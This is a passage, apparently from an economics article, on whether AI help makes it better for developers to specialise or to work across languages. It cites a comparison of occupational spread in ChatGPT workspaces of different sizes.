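AI helps each developer more in the unfamiliar language, but they still produce more in total if they specialise. However, dividing the work requires meetings and explanations. If these reduce output by a quarter, specialising yields 15 without AI and 22.5 with it. The developers would then do better to specialise before AI and to each work in both languages afterwards.

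This suggests that roles should broaden most where handing work to a specialist is expensive or impossible. Chin and Richmond found some support for this by comparing workspaces, the groups of users on a company's ChatGPT account, of different sizes. Among people who sent a typical number of messages, 18.9 percent of messages from workspaces with two to five seats concerned another occupation, compared with 16.3 percent from those with more than 100. The difference is small, and among the heaviest users the share did not decline steadily with workspace size.
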